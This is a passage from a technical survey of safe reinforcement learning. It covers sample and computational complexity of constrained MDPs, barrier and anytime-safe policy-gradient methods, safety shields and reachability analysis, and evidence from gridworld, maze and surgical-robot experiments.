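| Müller and colleagues | nothing in advance | strict count grows more slowly than K |
| Liu and colleagues, first algorithm | a safe policy and its cost | none, with high probability |
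| Liu and colleagues, second algorithm | an achievable cost below the limit | net count stays below a constant |
| Bura and colleagues | a safe policy and its cost | none, with high probability |

Requiring safety throughout training also raises the number of samples needed. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) lists $S^2A/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\xi^2)$ as the best rate for this setting with finitely many states, where ξ is how far the known safe policy stays below the limit. If ξ equals the Slater constant, this is S/(1−γ) times the bound for a strictly safe final policy, or about 4,000 times for 81 states and γ = 0.98. Both bounds are upper limits for particular algorithms, so a better algorithm might narrow the gap.

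### Why these bounds do not carry over to cart-pole

All of the bounds above count states, and a cart's position can take infinitely many values. The obvious remedy is to cut each of cart-pole's four numbers into 10 ranges, which gives 10,000 boxes. With 2 actions, episodes of 200 steps and an accepted error of 20 points, the relaxed formula gives

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ =\ \frac{10{,}000\times 2\times 200^3}{20^2}\ =\ 400\text{ million episodes}.$$

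At 50 pushes per second, this would take about 50 years of uninterrupted balancing. Splitting each range in half multiplies the number of boxes by 2⁴ = 16 and raises the total to 6.4 billion episodes. The same split would multiply the number of boxes by 2,048 for Hopper and by 131,072 for Walker.

Common deep reinforcement learning methods typically learn to balance the pole in hundreds or a few thousand episodes. The formula gives at least 100,000 times as many, even with its constants and logarithms left out.

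Much of the gap comes from treating the boxes as unrelated, whereas a neural network applies what it learns at a lean of 3 degrees to a lean of 4 degrees. A competent agent also keeps the pole nearly upright and never enters most of the boxes. And good behavior is simple to describe, since an agent can balance the pole by pushing right when a weighted sum of the four numbers is positive and left otherwise.

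The two figures also measure different things. The formula covers every problem of its size, while a successful training run shows only that one method worked on one easy problem, not that it would stay within a cost limit.

The theorems don't strictly guarantee anything for cart-pole either, even with 400 million episodes, because they assume that the current box alone determines the probabilities of the next box. Dividing the angles from −12 to 12 degrees into ten ranges makes each box 2.4 degrees wide, and the next box also depends on where the pole is within the current one, which depends on how it got there. Smaller boxes reduce the error from this assumption, but each refinement multiplies the number of episodes needed.

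### Features and smoothness instead of states

In a linear CMDP, a list of d known numbers, the features, describes each state-action pair. The reward, the cost and the probability of every next state must all be weighted sums of these features. For learners with a simulator, *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* proves bounds of

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)\ \text{(strict)}.$$

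The guarantee no longer depends on the number of states. The algorithm queries the simulator only at a small core set of roughly d state-action pairs, chosen so that their features cover those of all other pairs well. It predicts the values of the remaining pairs by linear regression.

With 20 features, γ = 0.98 and ε = 5, the relaxed linear bound is 100 million queries. The finite-state bound is the same for 10,000 states and 2 actions. With a billion states, the finite-state bound would rise to 10 trillion, while the linear bound would still be 100 million.

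The linear assumption is restrictive, and cart-pole violates it. Cart-pole's physics is deterministic, so each push in a given state leads to exactly one next state. If d features describe all the transition probabilities of such a system exactly, it can have at most d different next states, but a moving cart has infinitely many. The assumption can hold when there are random disturbances, but someone still has to supply the right features before learning starts.

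Gaussian-process models rely on smoothness instead. They predict an unknown function, such as the next state or the danger of an action, from nearby measurements and give an uncertainty for each prediction. An agent can then avoid any action that might be too dangerous given that uncertainty. The number of measurements needed depends on how quickly the function changes. In 4 dimensions, it is 16 if two measurements along each axis are enough, but 10,000 if the function varies so much that each axis needs ten.

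Smoothness therefore helps a great deal in few dimensions, but in Walker's 17 dimensions even two measurements per axis require 131,072 measurements in total. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, call such methods impractical for large state spaces. They also point out that Gaussian-process methods that learn a system's dynamics keep exploration safe but do not guarantee how much reward the final policy earns.

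### What a safe policy-gradient method costs

Policy-gradient methods describe the policy with a list of parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly adjust θ in the direction that improves the results. They do not have to model the states, so the proofs rely on conditions on the policy instead of the number of states.

The 2023 method of Ni and Kamgarpour starts from a known safe policy and, for a single constraint, maximises

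$$V_r^{\pi_\theta}\ +\ \eta\,\log\!\left(b-V_c^{\pi_\theta}\right),$$

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the expected cost approaches the limit, so it acts as a barrier. In each update, the pressure to reduce cost has a weight of η divided by the remaining margin. With η = 0.1, this weight is 0.1 when the margin is 1, and 10 when the margin is 0.01. The method also shortens its steps near the limit so that no update crosses it.

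Because the agent divides by the margin, it must estimate a small margin very accurately. The policies may come within order η of the limit, where each update takes on the order of 1/η⁴ episodes. The method makes about 1/η² updates, and its final error ε is proportional to η, so the total number of episodes grows as 1/ε⁶. An earlier algorithm, C-NPG-PDA, has a rate of 1/ε⁴ under the same condition on the policy, but it ensures safety only on average over all its policies.

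| Accepted error ε | Safe on average, 1/ε⁴ | Every policy safe, 1/ε⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.05 | 160,000 | 64 million |

Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the extra factor of 1/ε² to safe exploration. Their comparison with C-NPG-PDA does not establish this, because C-NPG-PDA uses a generative model and theirs uses only ordinary episodes. Their list of earlier results also includes a method that works without a generative model, but its sample requirement grows as 1/ε⁶ and it limits only the average violation. They leave open whether any safe method could need fewer samples than theirs.

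The figures in the table are also not realistic totals, because they omit every other factor. Ni and Kamgarpour's (2026) fuller rate for the barrier method includes the 22nd power of 1/(1−γ), which alone is about 10³⁷ for γ = 0.98.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The barrier method's convergence proof requires Fisher non-degeneracy, which means that every possible change of the parameters noticeably affects the action probabilities. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that networks with a softmax output, the usual way to choose among a few discrete actions, violate this condition as the policy becomes deterministic, and good policies often become nearly deterministic.

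Common networks also violate the condition because their parameters can move in a direction that has no effect on the actions. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, one can double the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out without changing any action.

The proof of safety itself requires bounded first and second derivatives of the log-probability of each action. In a network with several layers, the effect of a weight in the first layer is proportional to the weights in later layers, so the derivatives have no fixed bound unless the designer restricts all the weights. ReLU units also have no derivative at zero. Smooth units and bounded weights would meet the requirement, though the resulting constants may be very large.

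Larger networks do better at representing good behavior, which the guarantees also require of the policy class. Ni and Kamgarpour show that the error from a limited policy class shrinks as the network becomes richer. But a network with random initial weights is not known to be safe, so the designer must first obtain a safe policy. A related problem arises with linear CMDPs, where the proof requires features fixed in advance but a neural network learns its features during training.

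### Anytime safe updates

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim for training that an engineer can stop after any update and still have a safe policy. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, runs N episodes with the current policy and uses them to estimate its expected cost and the directions in which reward and cost increase. It then chooses the new parameters by solving a small optimisation problem with an explicit solution. With the limit written as zero, the new parameters θ′ must satisfy

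$$\alpha h\,V_c(\theta)+\nabla V_c(\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)+\frac{1}{2h}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2\ \le\ 0 .$$

Here h is the step size, and α controls how much of the remaining margin an update may use. The gradient term estimates the change in cost, and the squared term allows for the error in this estimate. If h is small enough, the squared term is larger than any error caused by the cost function's curvature, so updating a safe policy always gives another safe policy.

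This holds exactly only when the estimates are exact. Otherwise the guarantee holds with probability 1 − 2δ per update, provided that the number of episodes is at least of order

$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2\log(d/\delta)}{M^2},$$

where d is now the number of policy parameters, σ measures the noise in the estimates, and M grows with the margin and the step length. When M halves, the requirement quadruples. The number of parameters also enters the bound, which is discouraging for large networks. And the method converges only to the neighbourhood of a point where no small change helps, which may be far from the best safe policy.

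Mestres and colleagues tested RL-SGF on a simulated robot that moves among five obstacles in a 10×10 area. The policy set the robot's velocity directly, and training started from a safe policy that pushed the robot away from the obstacles. Each of the 1,500 updates used 100 episodes. Averaged over five seeds, 99.96% of RL-SGF's policies during training had an estimated cost within the limit. CPO reached 99.88% with slightly lower reward. A Lagrangian method reached 85% or 27%, depending on the initial value of its multiplier.

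With 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of the policies exceeded the limit, and with 400 episodes none did. If the number of updates stays at 1,500, removing those unsafe policies, at most about six, takes 600,000 episodes instead of 15,000. Mestres and colleagues think the good results at 10 episodes suggest that their bound may be too cautious for this problem.

The experiment is weaker evidence of safety than the percentages suggest. A policy counted as safe if its estimated average cost was within the limit, and the constraint was loose. According to the formula that motivates the constraint, a policy within the limit avoids collisions with a probability of at least 1 − 0.01 × 50, or 50%. The actual collision rate may have been much lower than 50%, but the percentages do not measure it.

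Mestres and colleagues also built the policy on a 20×20 grid of points. They needed 4,000 points instead of 400 for a second robot, which had to steer, because its heading added a third dimension. The number of parameters, rather than the number of states, therefore grows with the number of dimensions.

### Learning from related tasks first

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) reduce the number of real-world samples by moving much of the learning into a simulator, where safety violations do no harm. The agent first practises there on many tasks from the same family, such as controlling robots with different friction. It keeps a nearly optimal policy for each representative task and one policy that is safe on all of them.

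On a new task, the agent starts with the safe policy. It then picks the stored policy with the highest predicted reward and uses it in a small, gradually increasing share of episodes. If the observed reward or cost differs from the prediction by more than chance and the known training errors can explain, the agent discards that policy and tries the next. The number of samples from the new task is of order

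$$\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\xi^2},$$

where C is the number of representative tasks needed to cover nearly the whole family. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a lower bound of the same order.

This saves samples when C is small compared with the number of states and actions. But the representative tasks must lie close together. With γ = 0.9 and ε = ξ = 1, every likely task must be within about 0.001 of a representative one, measured by the largest difference in rewards, costs or probabilities. If the tasks vary evenly in n independent ways, C grows roughly as (1/ε)ⁿ, so training offers little benefit. The method also requires one policy that is safe on every task in the family, which may not exist if the tasks differ widely.

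Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a 7×7 grid where the tasks differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray. They compared it on ten new tasks with other methods, including the barrier method and a successor to DOPE. All the methods started from the same safe policy and stayed within the limit, but the new one had about half the regret of the best alternative. The conditions were favorable because a single number described each task and the agent had the exact model during training.

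## Running time: planning, hardness and the computation of shields

Sample bounds don't count the computation between episodes. An agent can have enough data after a million episodes and still need years to compute a policy from it. The computing time depends heavily on the kind of constraint and on whether the policy may choose actions randomly.

### Planning with a linear program

An agent that knows the transition probabilities of a finite CMDP can find the best policy with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear equations and inequalities. Action probabilities are a poor choice of variables, because the chance of reaching a state at step 10 depends on products of the choices at steps 1 to 9. The program uses state-action frequencies instead. The variable $x_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a, and the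 problem becomes

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{h,s,a} r(s,a)\,x_h(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{h,s,a} c(s,a)\,x_h(s,a)\le b .$$

The frequencies must also agree with the way the system moves. The total frequency of a state at one step has to equal the probability that flows into it from the step before:

$$\sum_a x_{h+1}(s',a)\ =\ \sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_h(s,a).$$

Dividing $x_h(s,a)$ by the total frequency of state s at step h gives the policy's probability of taking action a. For the delivery robot, the program has two variables, one for each route, that sum to 1, and the cost limit is 0.2 × fast ≤ 0.1. The best solution sets both variables to 0.5, which means choosing the route by a coin toss.

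With 81 squares, 4 actions and 50 steps, the program has 16,200 variables and 4,050 equations, which ordinary software can easily solve. The program becomes larger when the agent has only estimates of the transition probabilities. An algorithm such as DOPE searches for the most favorable model that fits the data, so both P and x are unknown, and their product is no longer linear.

The extended linear program solves this with a variable $z_h(s,a,s')$ for each transition, the probability of being in s, taking a and moving to s′. If $\hat P$ is the estimate and β its uncertainty, the fit to the data is again a pair of linear inequalities:

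$$(\hat P-\beta)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y)\ \le\ z_h(s,a,s')\ \le\ (\hat P+\beta)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y).$$

The number of variables grows from SAH to S²AH, or from 16,200 to 1.3 million in the example, and the program has 2.6 million inequalities. An agent that replans after every episode has to solve a program of this size after each one. If the agent knows in advance that each move ends in one of five squares, 81,000 variables are enough.

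### Repeated planning with a multiplier

Lagrangian methods avoid the large program by making one backward planning pass for each new value of the multiplier. A pass over the grid requires about 1.3 million multiplications, which take roughly a millisecond.

The number of passes can be very large. The 2026 online algorithm by Liu and colleagues makes on the order of H⁴/ε⁴ passes before each episode for relaxed feasibility and H⁶/(ζ⁴ε²) for strict feasibility. With H = 50 and ε = 5, the first formula gives 10,000 passes. The table combines these figures with the earlier episode counts for 81 states and 4 actions, again without constants.

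| Target | Episodes | Passes per episode | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, ε = 5 | 1.6 million | 10,000 | 16 billion |
| Relaxed, ε = 2.5 | 6.5 million | 160,000 | 1 trillion |
| Strict, ε = 5, ζ = 5 | 162 million | 1 million | 162 trillion |
| Strict, ε = 5, ζ = 1 | 4.1 billion | 625 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |

At a millisecond per pass, the computation in the first row takes about six months and the one in the third about 5,000 years. Halving the error under relaxed feasibility takes 4 times as many episodes but 64 times as much computation.

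The estimated model changes only when a visit count doubles, which happens fewer than 340,000 times in the first row. A program could therefore reuse the old plan in most episodes, which would reduce the running time from six months to about 40 days.

The algorithm needs so many passes because the planning error shrinks only with the square root of their number. A linear program would solve each planning problem directly, but the policy would then depend on all the estimated probabilities at once, and Liu and colleagues expect that this would lead to a worse sample bound. Their algorithm therefore does more computation so that they can prove it needs fewer samples. In practice, an engineer would stop once the policy no longer improved.

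### Ruling out randomness

Many engineers would not accept a policy that chooses actions at random. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. The best policy needs little randomness. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a discounted problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one cost limit, that policy chooses at random between two actions in at most one state.

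Removing that one coin toss makes the problem NP-hard, as Feinberg showed in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000). If an NP-hard problem could be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, then so could many famous problems for which no polynomial-time method is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

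Feinberg's proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a traveller can visit every city on a road map exactly once and return to the start. Suppose there are five cities, each visit to the start earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A deterministic policy without memory always leaves a city by the same road, so if it returns to the start, it repeats one loop forever. A loop through all five cities gives a total reward and a total cost of 1/(1 − 0.9⁵) = 2.44 each, while a loop through four gives 2.91. A policy with a reward of at least 2.44 and a cost of at most 2.44 must therefore visit all five cities, so finding one solves the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

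This argument fails when randomness is allowed, because a random policy can reach 2.44 without a full tour by mixing a shorter loop with a route that never returns. *Hamiltonian Cycles and Subsets of Discounted Occupational Measures* describes the same difference geometrically. The possible frequencies form a many-sided solid, and the Hamiltonian cycles are some of its corners. A linear program finds the corner with the highest reward, but it cannot restrict its search to the corners that are Hamiltonian cycles.

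The problem is also hard without discounting. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that even deciding whether any deterministic policy can meet both a reward target and a cost limit is NP-hard, with or without a fixed horizon.

### Budgets that must hold at every moment

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) studies a budget that the running total of cost may never exceed in any episode. For example, a car must not run out of fuel on any trip, however low its average consumption, and refuelling counts as a negative cost.

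This problem is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. Suppose a robot passes 50 parcels, one per step, and decides whether to pick up each one. The parcels differ in value and weight, and the robot can carry at most 100 kg. Choosing the most valuable load is the knapsack problem, with 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible loads. Choosing at random doesn't help, because every load the robot might end up with has to be within the limit, so it does at least as well by always taking the most valuable of those loads.

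With two such budgets, finding any policy that meets both is NP-hard. Suppose the parcels weigh 200 kg in total, and the robot and a colleague, who takes whatever the robot leaves, can each carry 100 kg. They must divide the parcels into two loads of equal weight, which is another classic hard problem. McMahan and Zhu conclude that with two or more budgets, it is also NP-hard to find a policy that satisfies them and comes within any given distance of the best reward, since accepting a lower reward doesn't make the constraints easier to satisfy.

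These are worst cases, and many practical problems are easier. The agent can add its running total of cost to the state, like the robot that counts its remaining bumps, and then plan as if there were no constraint. Planning time grows at least in proportion to the number of different totals. If every parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms, there are at most 101 totals up to 100 kg. With arbitrary weights, the number can double at every step. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute for only 15 steps, which can produce 32,768 totals.

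### Small relaxations that restore polynomial time

Rounding keeps the number of totals small. If the planner rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, the rounding error after H steps is at most ε. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the budget, but may exceed the budget by ε. McMahan and Zhu prove that the planner runs in polynomial time if the number of budgets is fixed and no single cost is extremely large. The number of budgets appears in the exponent of the running time, because two budgets with 1,000 rounded totals each have a million combinations.

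In the experiments, planning 100 steps took 2 seconds when the method allowed costs to exceed the budget by 10%, and less than a thousandth of a second when the allowed excess was 100%. This case was easy because the budget was 100 and no step cost more than 1, so no policy could exceed the budget. With the larger tolerance, rounding turned every cost into zero. The timings therefore show how the method scales with the number of cost totals, but they don't test it on a tight budget.

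As with a limit on average cost, the planner can stay within the original budget by starting from a slightly lower one, but this weakens the guarantee on reward. On random problems with up to 50 steps and tighter budgets, McMahan and Zhu found that little reward was lost even in the worst of ten trials.

McMahan's 2024 method looks for the lowest-cost policy that earns a required reward, rather than the highest-reward policy within a budget. The method adds to each state the reward that the agent still has to earn from there. With each action, the agent also sets a new requirement for each possible next state. For example, if it must earn 10 and its action leads to A or B with equal probability, it can require 10 from each, or 15 from A and 5 from B. The method rounds these requirements rather than the costs, so the policy stays within the budget and its reward is at most ε below the best.

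This works for deterministic policies with one limit on average cost or one anytime budget. The running time is polynomial, of order H⁷S⁵A/ε³ when rewards are at most 1 per step, but it can still be impractical. For 81 states, 4 actions, H = 50 and ε = 5, this is about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, or nearly 3,000 years at a billion operations per second. McMahan describes a refinement that shortens the time.

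Several harder cases also become tractable if the policy may violate its constraints slightly. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that loses no reward and exceeds the constraints by at most ε. The result extends to chance constraints, multiple constraints and mixtures of constraint types. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can offer a better guarantee for this whole class of problems.

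| Constraint | Exact solution | Relaxation that gives polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost limits, random policy | polynomial time | none needed |
| One average cost limit, deterministic policy | NP-hard | reward ε below the best |
| One anytime budget | NP-hard | reward ε below the best, or budget exceeded by ε |
| Two or more anytime budgets | NP-hard even to satisfy | budgets exceeded by ε |
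| Chance constraint | NP-hard even to satisfy | constraint exceeded by ε |

The relaxed results also require bounds on the rewards or costs. Lu and Yi had to assume a planner for their chance constraints because of the result in the last row.

### Computing a shield for a finite model

A shield for a state-wise constraint avoids these difficulties because computing it only requires identifying the actions after which the agent can still stay safe. This doesn't depend on the reward or require finding the best policy.

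The computation starts by combining the map with the safety rule. In Alshiekh and colleagues' grid, the robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The software pairs each of the 81 squares with a count of 0, 1 or 2 consecutive steps on a bomb, which makes at most 243 states, plus one for when the rule has been broken. Each additional rule with three counts triples the number of states, so ten such rules in total would give about 4.8 million.

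Next, the software works backward from the states where the rule is already broken. It marks those states, then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until there are no new states to mark. If there is an opponent, the software assumes it makes the move that is worst for the agent.

A car approaching a cliff shows why this takes several rounds. Suppose the car moves 4 squares per step and can slow down by 1 each step. With full braking, it travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 more squares before it stops. If the cliff is 5 squares away, the car goes over the edge on the third step even with full braking, so the software marks this state in the third round.

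Finally, for every unmarked state, the shield permits only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state. At least one such action always exists, because otherwise the software would have marked the state too. The unmarked states therefore form an invariant set for any policy that obeys the shield. During training, checking an action requires only a table lookup.

With suitable bookkeeping, the software examines each possible transition only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the combined model. This is why Alshiekh and colleagues' shields took only seconds to compute.

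### Shields that allow a small risk

When actions can fail at random, a shield that rules out all risk may leave the agent no useful actions. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state to a number p. For each state, they first compute β(s), the lowest probability of eventual harm that any policy can achieve from there. It equals 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies

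$$\beta(s)\ =\ \min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(s').$$

A linear program can solve these equations, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use value iteration, which is usually faster on large models. Value iteration starts with a guess for every state and applies the formula repeatedly. If the guess is 0 for all safe states, the values approach β from below, so stopping early would make the system look safer than it is. They therefore use interval iteration, a version that also approaches β from above. It stops when the two bounds are close, and the shield uses the upper one.

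Capping the risk of each action separately would not be enough, because an agent that takes a 1% risk at every step has a 63% chance of coming to harm within 100 steps. The shield therefore adds a risk allowance to the state, starting at p. With every action, the agent divides its allowance among the possible next states. Suppose the allowance is 1% and an action leads to a bridge or a meadow with equal probability. The agent can assign 2% to the bridge and nothing to the meadow, because the average is still 1%. Each state must receive at least its β, since the agent could not keep to a smaller allowance.

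Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train inside the shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the risk stays at or below p throughout training. They also prove that the best reward within the shield approaches the best reward of any safe policy as the estimate of β improves, provided some policy has a risk strictly below p. The shield needs the true probabilities of all events that affect safety, but not the rewards.

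They trained PPO inside the shield on six tasks.

| Task | States | Allowed risk | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.1% | 25,000 |
| 9×9 grid with bombs | 81 | 5% | 25,000 |
| 15×15 grid with bombs | 900 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Bridge over lava, two versions | 400 each | 1% | 200,000 each |
| Pacman with one ghost | over 100,000 | 1% | 500,000 |

The shielded agent stayed within the allowed risk on every task and earned more reward than PPO-Lag and CPO. It learned more slowly than unshielded PPO on the bridge tasks, where the shortest path leads through the lava. The low risk limits may have put the other methods at a disadvantage. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues raised the allowed risk to 50%, PPO-Lag still failed on the 9×9 grid and in media streaming, but CPO found the best policy on both, though much more slowly than the shielded agent.

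The Pacman model is manageable only because it leaves out the coins. Each coin can be present or absent, so including 100 of them would multiply the number of states by 2¹⁰⁰. Coins do not affect whether the ghost catches the agent, so the shield can ignore them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report no running times and no timed comparison with linear programming, so the size of the Pacman model is the main evidence that the method scales.

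### Continuous systems and the size of the grid

For continuous systems, engineers can carry out a similar backward computation called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Instead of marking states as safe or unsafe, it gives each state x a safety margin V(x). Let ℓ(x) be the current distance from failure, negative if the system has already failed. V(x) is the smallest distance the system will ever reach under the best control and the worst disturbance. The computation starts with V = ℓ and repeats the update

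$$V_{\text{new}}(x)\ =\ \min\left\{\ell(x),\ \max_u\min_d V_{\text{old}}(x')\right\},$$

where u is the control, d the disturbance and x′ the resulting state one short time step later. As the time step shrinks to zero, the update becomes the partial differential equation that gives the method its name.

For instance, a car driving at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 50 metres from a cliff, its margin is 10 metres. If it is 30 metres away, the margin is −10 metres and the car cannot avoid the fall. A shield lets the learning agent drive while the margin is well above zero and switches to the backup policy, full braking, before the margin reaches zero.

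A computer usually stores V on a grid of points, and every update has to visit all of them. The table shows the grid's size and memory use with 100 points along each dimension and 4 bytes per point.

| Problem | Dimensions | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes |
| Hopper | 11 | 10²² | 40 billion terabytes |

The grid for mountain car needs very little memory and the one for cart-pole fits on a laptop, but the one for Hopper is too large to store. Reducing Hopper's grid to 20 points per dimension would place the points five times as far apart and still require about 800 terabytes.

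One way around this is to split a system into smaller parts. In the standard cart-pole equations, the pole's motion depends on its angle, its angular velocity and the push, but not on the cart's position. A grid of 10⁴ points is therefore enough to find the states from which the agent can keep the pole up. But the cart must also stay on its track, and the same push controls both. A state can be safe for the pole and the cart considered separately, yet the push that keeps the pole up may drive the cart off the track. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to treat the influence of one part on the other as a worst-case disturbance, which can rule out many safe states.

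Another way is to represent V with a neural network trained to satisfy the update at randomly chosen states, which avoids storing a grid. But the network can be wrong between those states, and an error where V is near zero can make a doomed state look safe. Without a separate proof about the trained network, safety can only be estimated from test samples.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) prove safety without using a grid in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. They approximate a trained neural policy by a much simpler controller. For a pendulum balanced upright, this controller is a weighted sum of the angle and the angular velocity. A constraint solver then looks for a polynomial E that is at most zero in every starting state, is positive in every unsafe state, and never increases while the simple controller is running. If it finds one, the states with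 E ≤ 0 include an invariant set that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones.

The simple controller serves as the backup policy. It takes over whenever the neural policy's next action would move the system outside the invariant set. In the pendulum simulations, the neural policy never needed correction. Zhu and colleagues report that the shield typically adds no more than a few percent to the running time across the control systems they tested.

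The invariant set may be much smaller than the true safe set, as it was for the pendulum, so the shield can forbid harmless actions. If the solver finds no suitable polynomial, the software must search for another controller. The proof covers only the equations given to the solver. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues replaced the non-polynomial terms with polynomial approximations, so the proof applies to the approximate pendulum.

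## Gridworld and maze experiments, and why they are limited evidence

Worst-case proofs don't show how a method performs on an ordinary problem. Researchers usually test this first on grids and mazes, where they can train an agent thousands of times with little computation. The results are often good, but they depend on features of these environments that a moving car or a walking robot doesn't share.

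### Shields on grids

In the 2017 experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, the robot learned by tabular Q-learning. This method keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. The number estimates the reward that will follow, and the method corrects it each time the robot tries that action in that state.

The design of the shield affected how well the agent learned. On the 15×9 grid, the agent found the best path only when it proposed a ranked list of three actions, the shield carried out the first safe one, and the agent was not penalized for the rejected ones. It learned a worse path when it proposed a single action or was penalized for rejected actions. On the 9×9 grid, an agent trained with heavy penalties and no shield never reached the top score.

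*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar comparison with PPO on two grids, averaging five runs per condition. On the first grid, slippery tiles lie next to lava, and the agent slips north or south with a probability of 0.1. One shield blocked actions with a risk above 1%, and the other blocked those above 0.1%. With either shield, the agents fell only a few times and earned high rewards early in training. Unshielded PPO also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. A few falls are expected even with a shield, because its threshold limits only the risk of each separate action.

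On the second grid, an opponent patrols a fixed route. A shield that allowed no risk kept the agent out of the opponent's way, and the agent soon learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent.

In both studies, the shield started with a model of the grid. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022), the software instead learned the model from the agent's experience. In each of 30 cycles, the agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the software then built a model and a shield from the recorded moves. The model kept only the type of terrain and the positions of neighbouring pits. The shield blocked any action whose chance of avoiding a pit over the next two steps was less than 95% of that of the safest available action.

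Tappler and colleagues tested this on three layouts in eight sizes each and repeated every experiment 30 times.

| Layout | Three smallest grids | Larger grids |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag, with pits close to the direct path | almost no difference | shielded agents reached the goal in about half as many episodes, and on the two largest grids unshielded agents never did so reliably |
| Walls and pits across the shortest path | hardly any difference | on the largest grid, shielded agents reached the goal reliably after 18,000 episodes, unshielded agents not even after 30,000 |
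| Slippery shortcuts | hardly any difference | hardly any difference |

The third layout probably needed no shield because its pits lie farther from the best path. On the three smallest wall grids, the learned model had slightly more states than the grid had squares, so it did not simplify the problem for the agent. On larger grids, the model had fewer states than the grid had squares, and the shield helped more as that gap grew. Someone who tested only the three smallest sizes would have concluded that learned shields do not help.

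These shields also had to learn from accidents, because during training the software treated actions with unknown effects as harmless. The agent could not have explored otherwise. On the zigzag grids, agents with and without a shield fell into pits in nearly every early episode.

### Standard agents on safety tests

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested general-purpose agents without any safety mechanism on eight tasks. The grids are at most 10×10 squares, and episodes last at most 100 steps. In four tasks, the reward leaves out something the designers care about, which is measured by a hidden score. In the other four, the reward covers everything they care about but is hard to earn safely.

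Two of the tasks resemble the problems in the rest of the field. In one, a robot on an island must reach a goal without touching the water, even while learning, and it observes its distance to the nearest water at every step. In the other, the lava world, the agent trains on a grid with a bridge and is then tested on one where the bridge has moved by one square.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per task. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well. They did poorly on the hidden scores, as expected, and struggled to earn the highest reward in the other four tasks.

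Leike and colleagues ran 20 seeds and averaged the results after discarding the worst quarter, because A2C sometimes collapses during training. This makes the comparison steadier, but it leaves out the runs that best show how badly training can go.

### From mazes to a surgical robot

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) tested one method on tasks ranging from simple mazes to a physical robot. The agent has two policies. The task policy chooses actions to earn reward, while a neural network called the safety critic estimates how likely each proposed action is to lead to a violation. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy takes over and steers towards safer states. This works like a shield, but the agent learns both policies and the critic from data, including violations recorded before training.

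Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its number of successes divided by its number of violations, after adding 1 to both. An agent with 99 successes and 4 violations scores 100/5 = 20. Across six simulated tasks with ten seeds each, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the best of five earlier safe methods.

Some findings from the mazes did not carry over to other tasks. The recovery policy had two versions, one that learned its actions directly and one that planned with a learned model of the robot's motion. In the mazes, both clearly beat the other methods, and the results gave no strong reason to prefer the planning version. But when the task was to pull a block out from among others without toppling any, only the planning version clearly beat them.

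In the physical test, a da Vinci surgical robot had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles, guided by 48×64-pixel images. The two alternatives to Recovery RL were a Lagrangian method and an agent that ignored the constraint, and Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the better one. Each method had only three runs.

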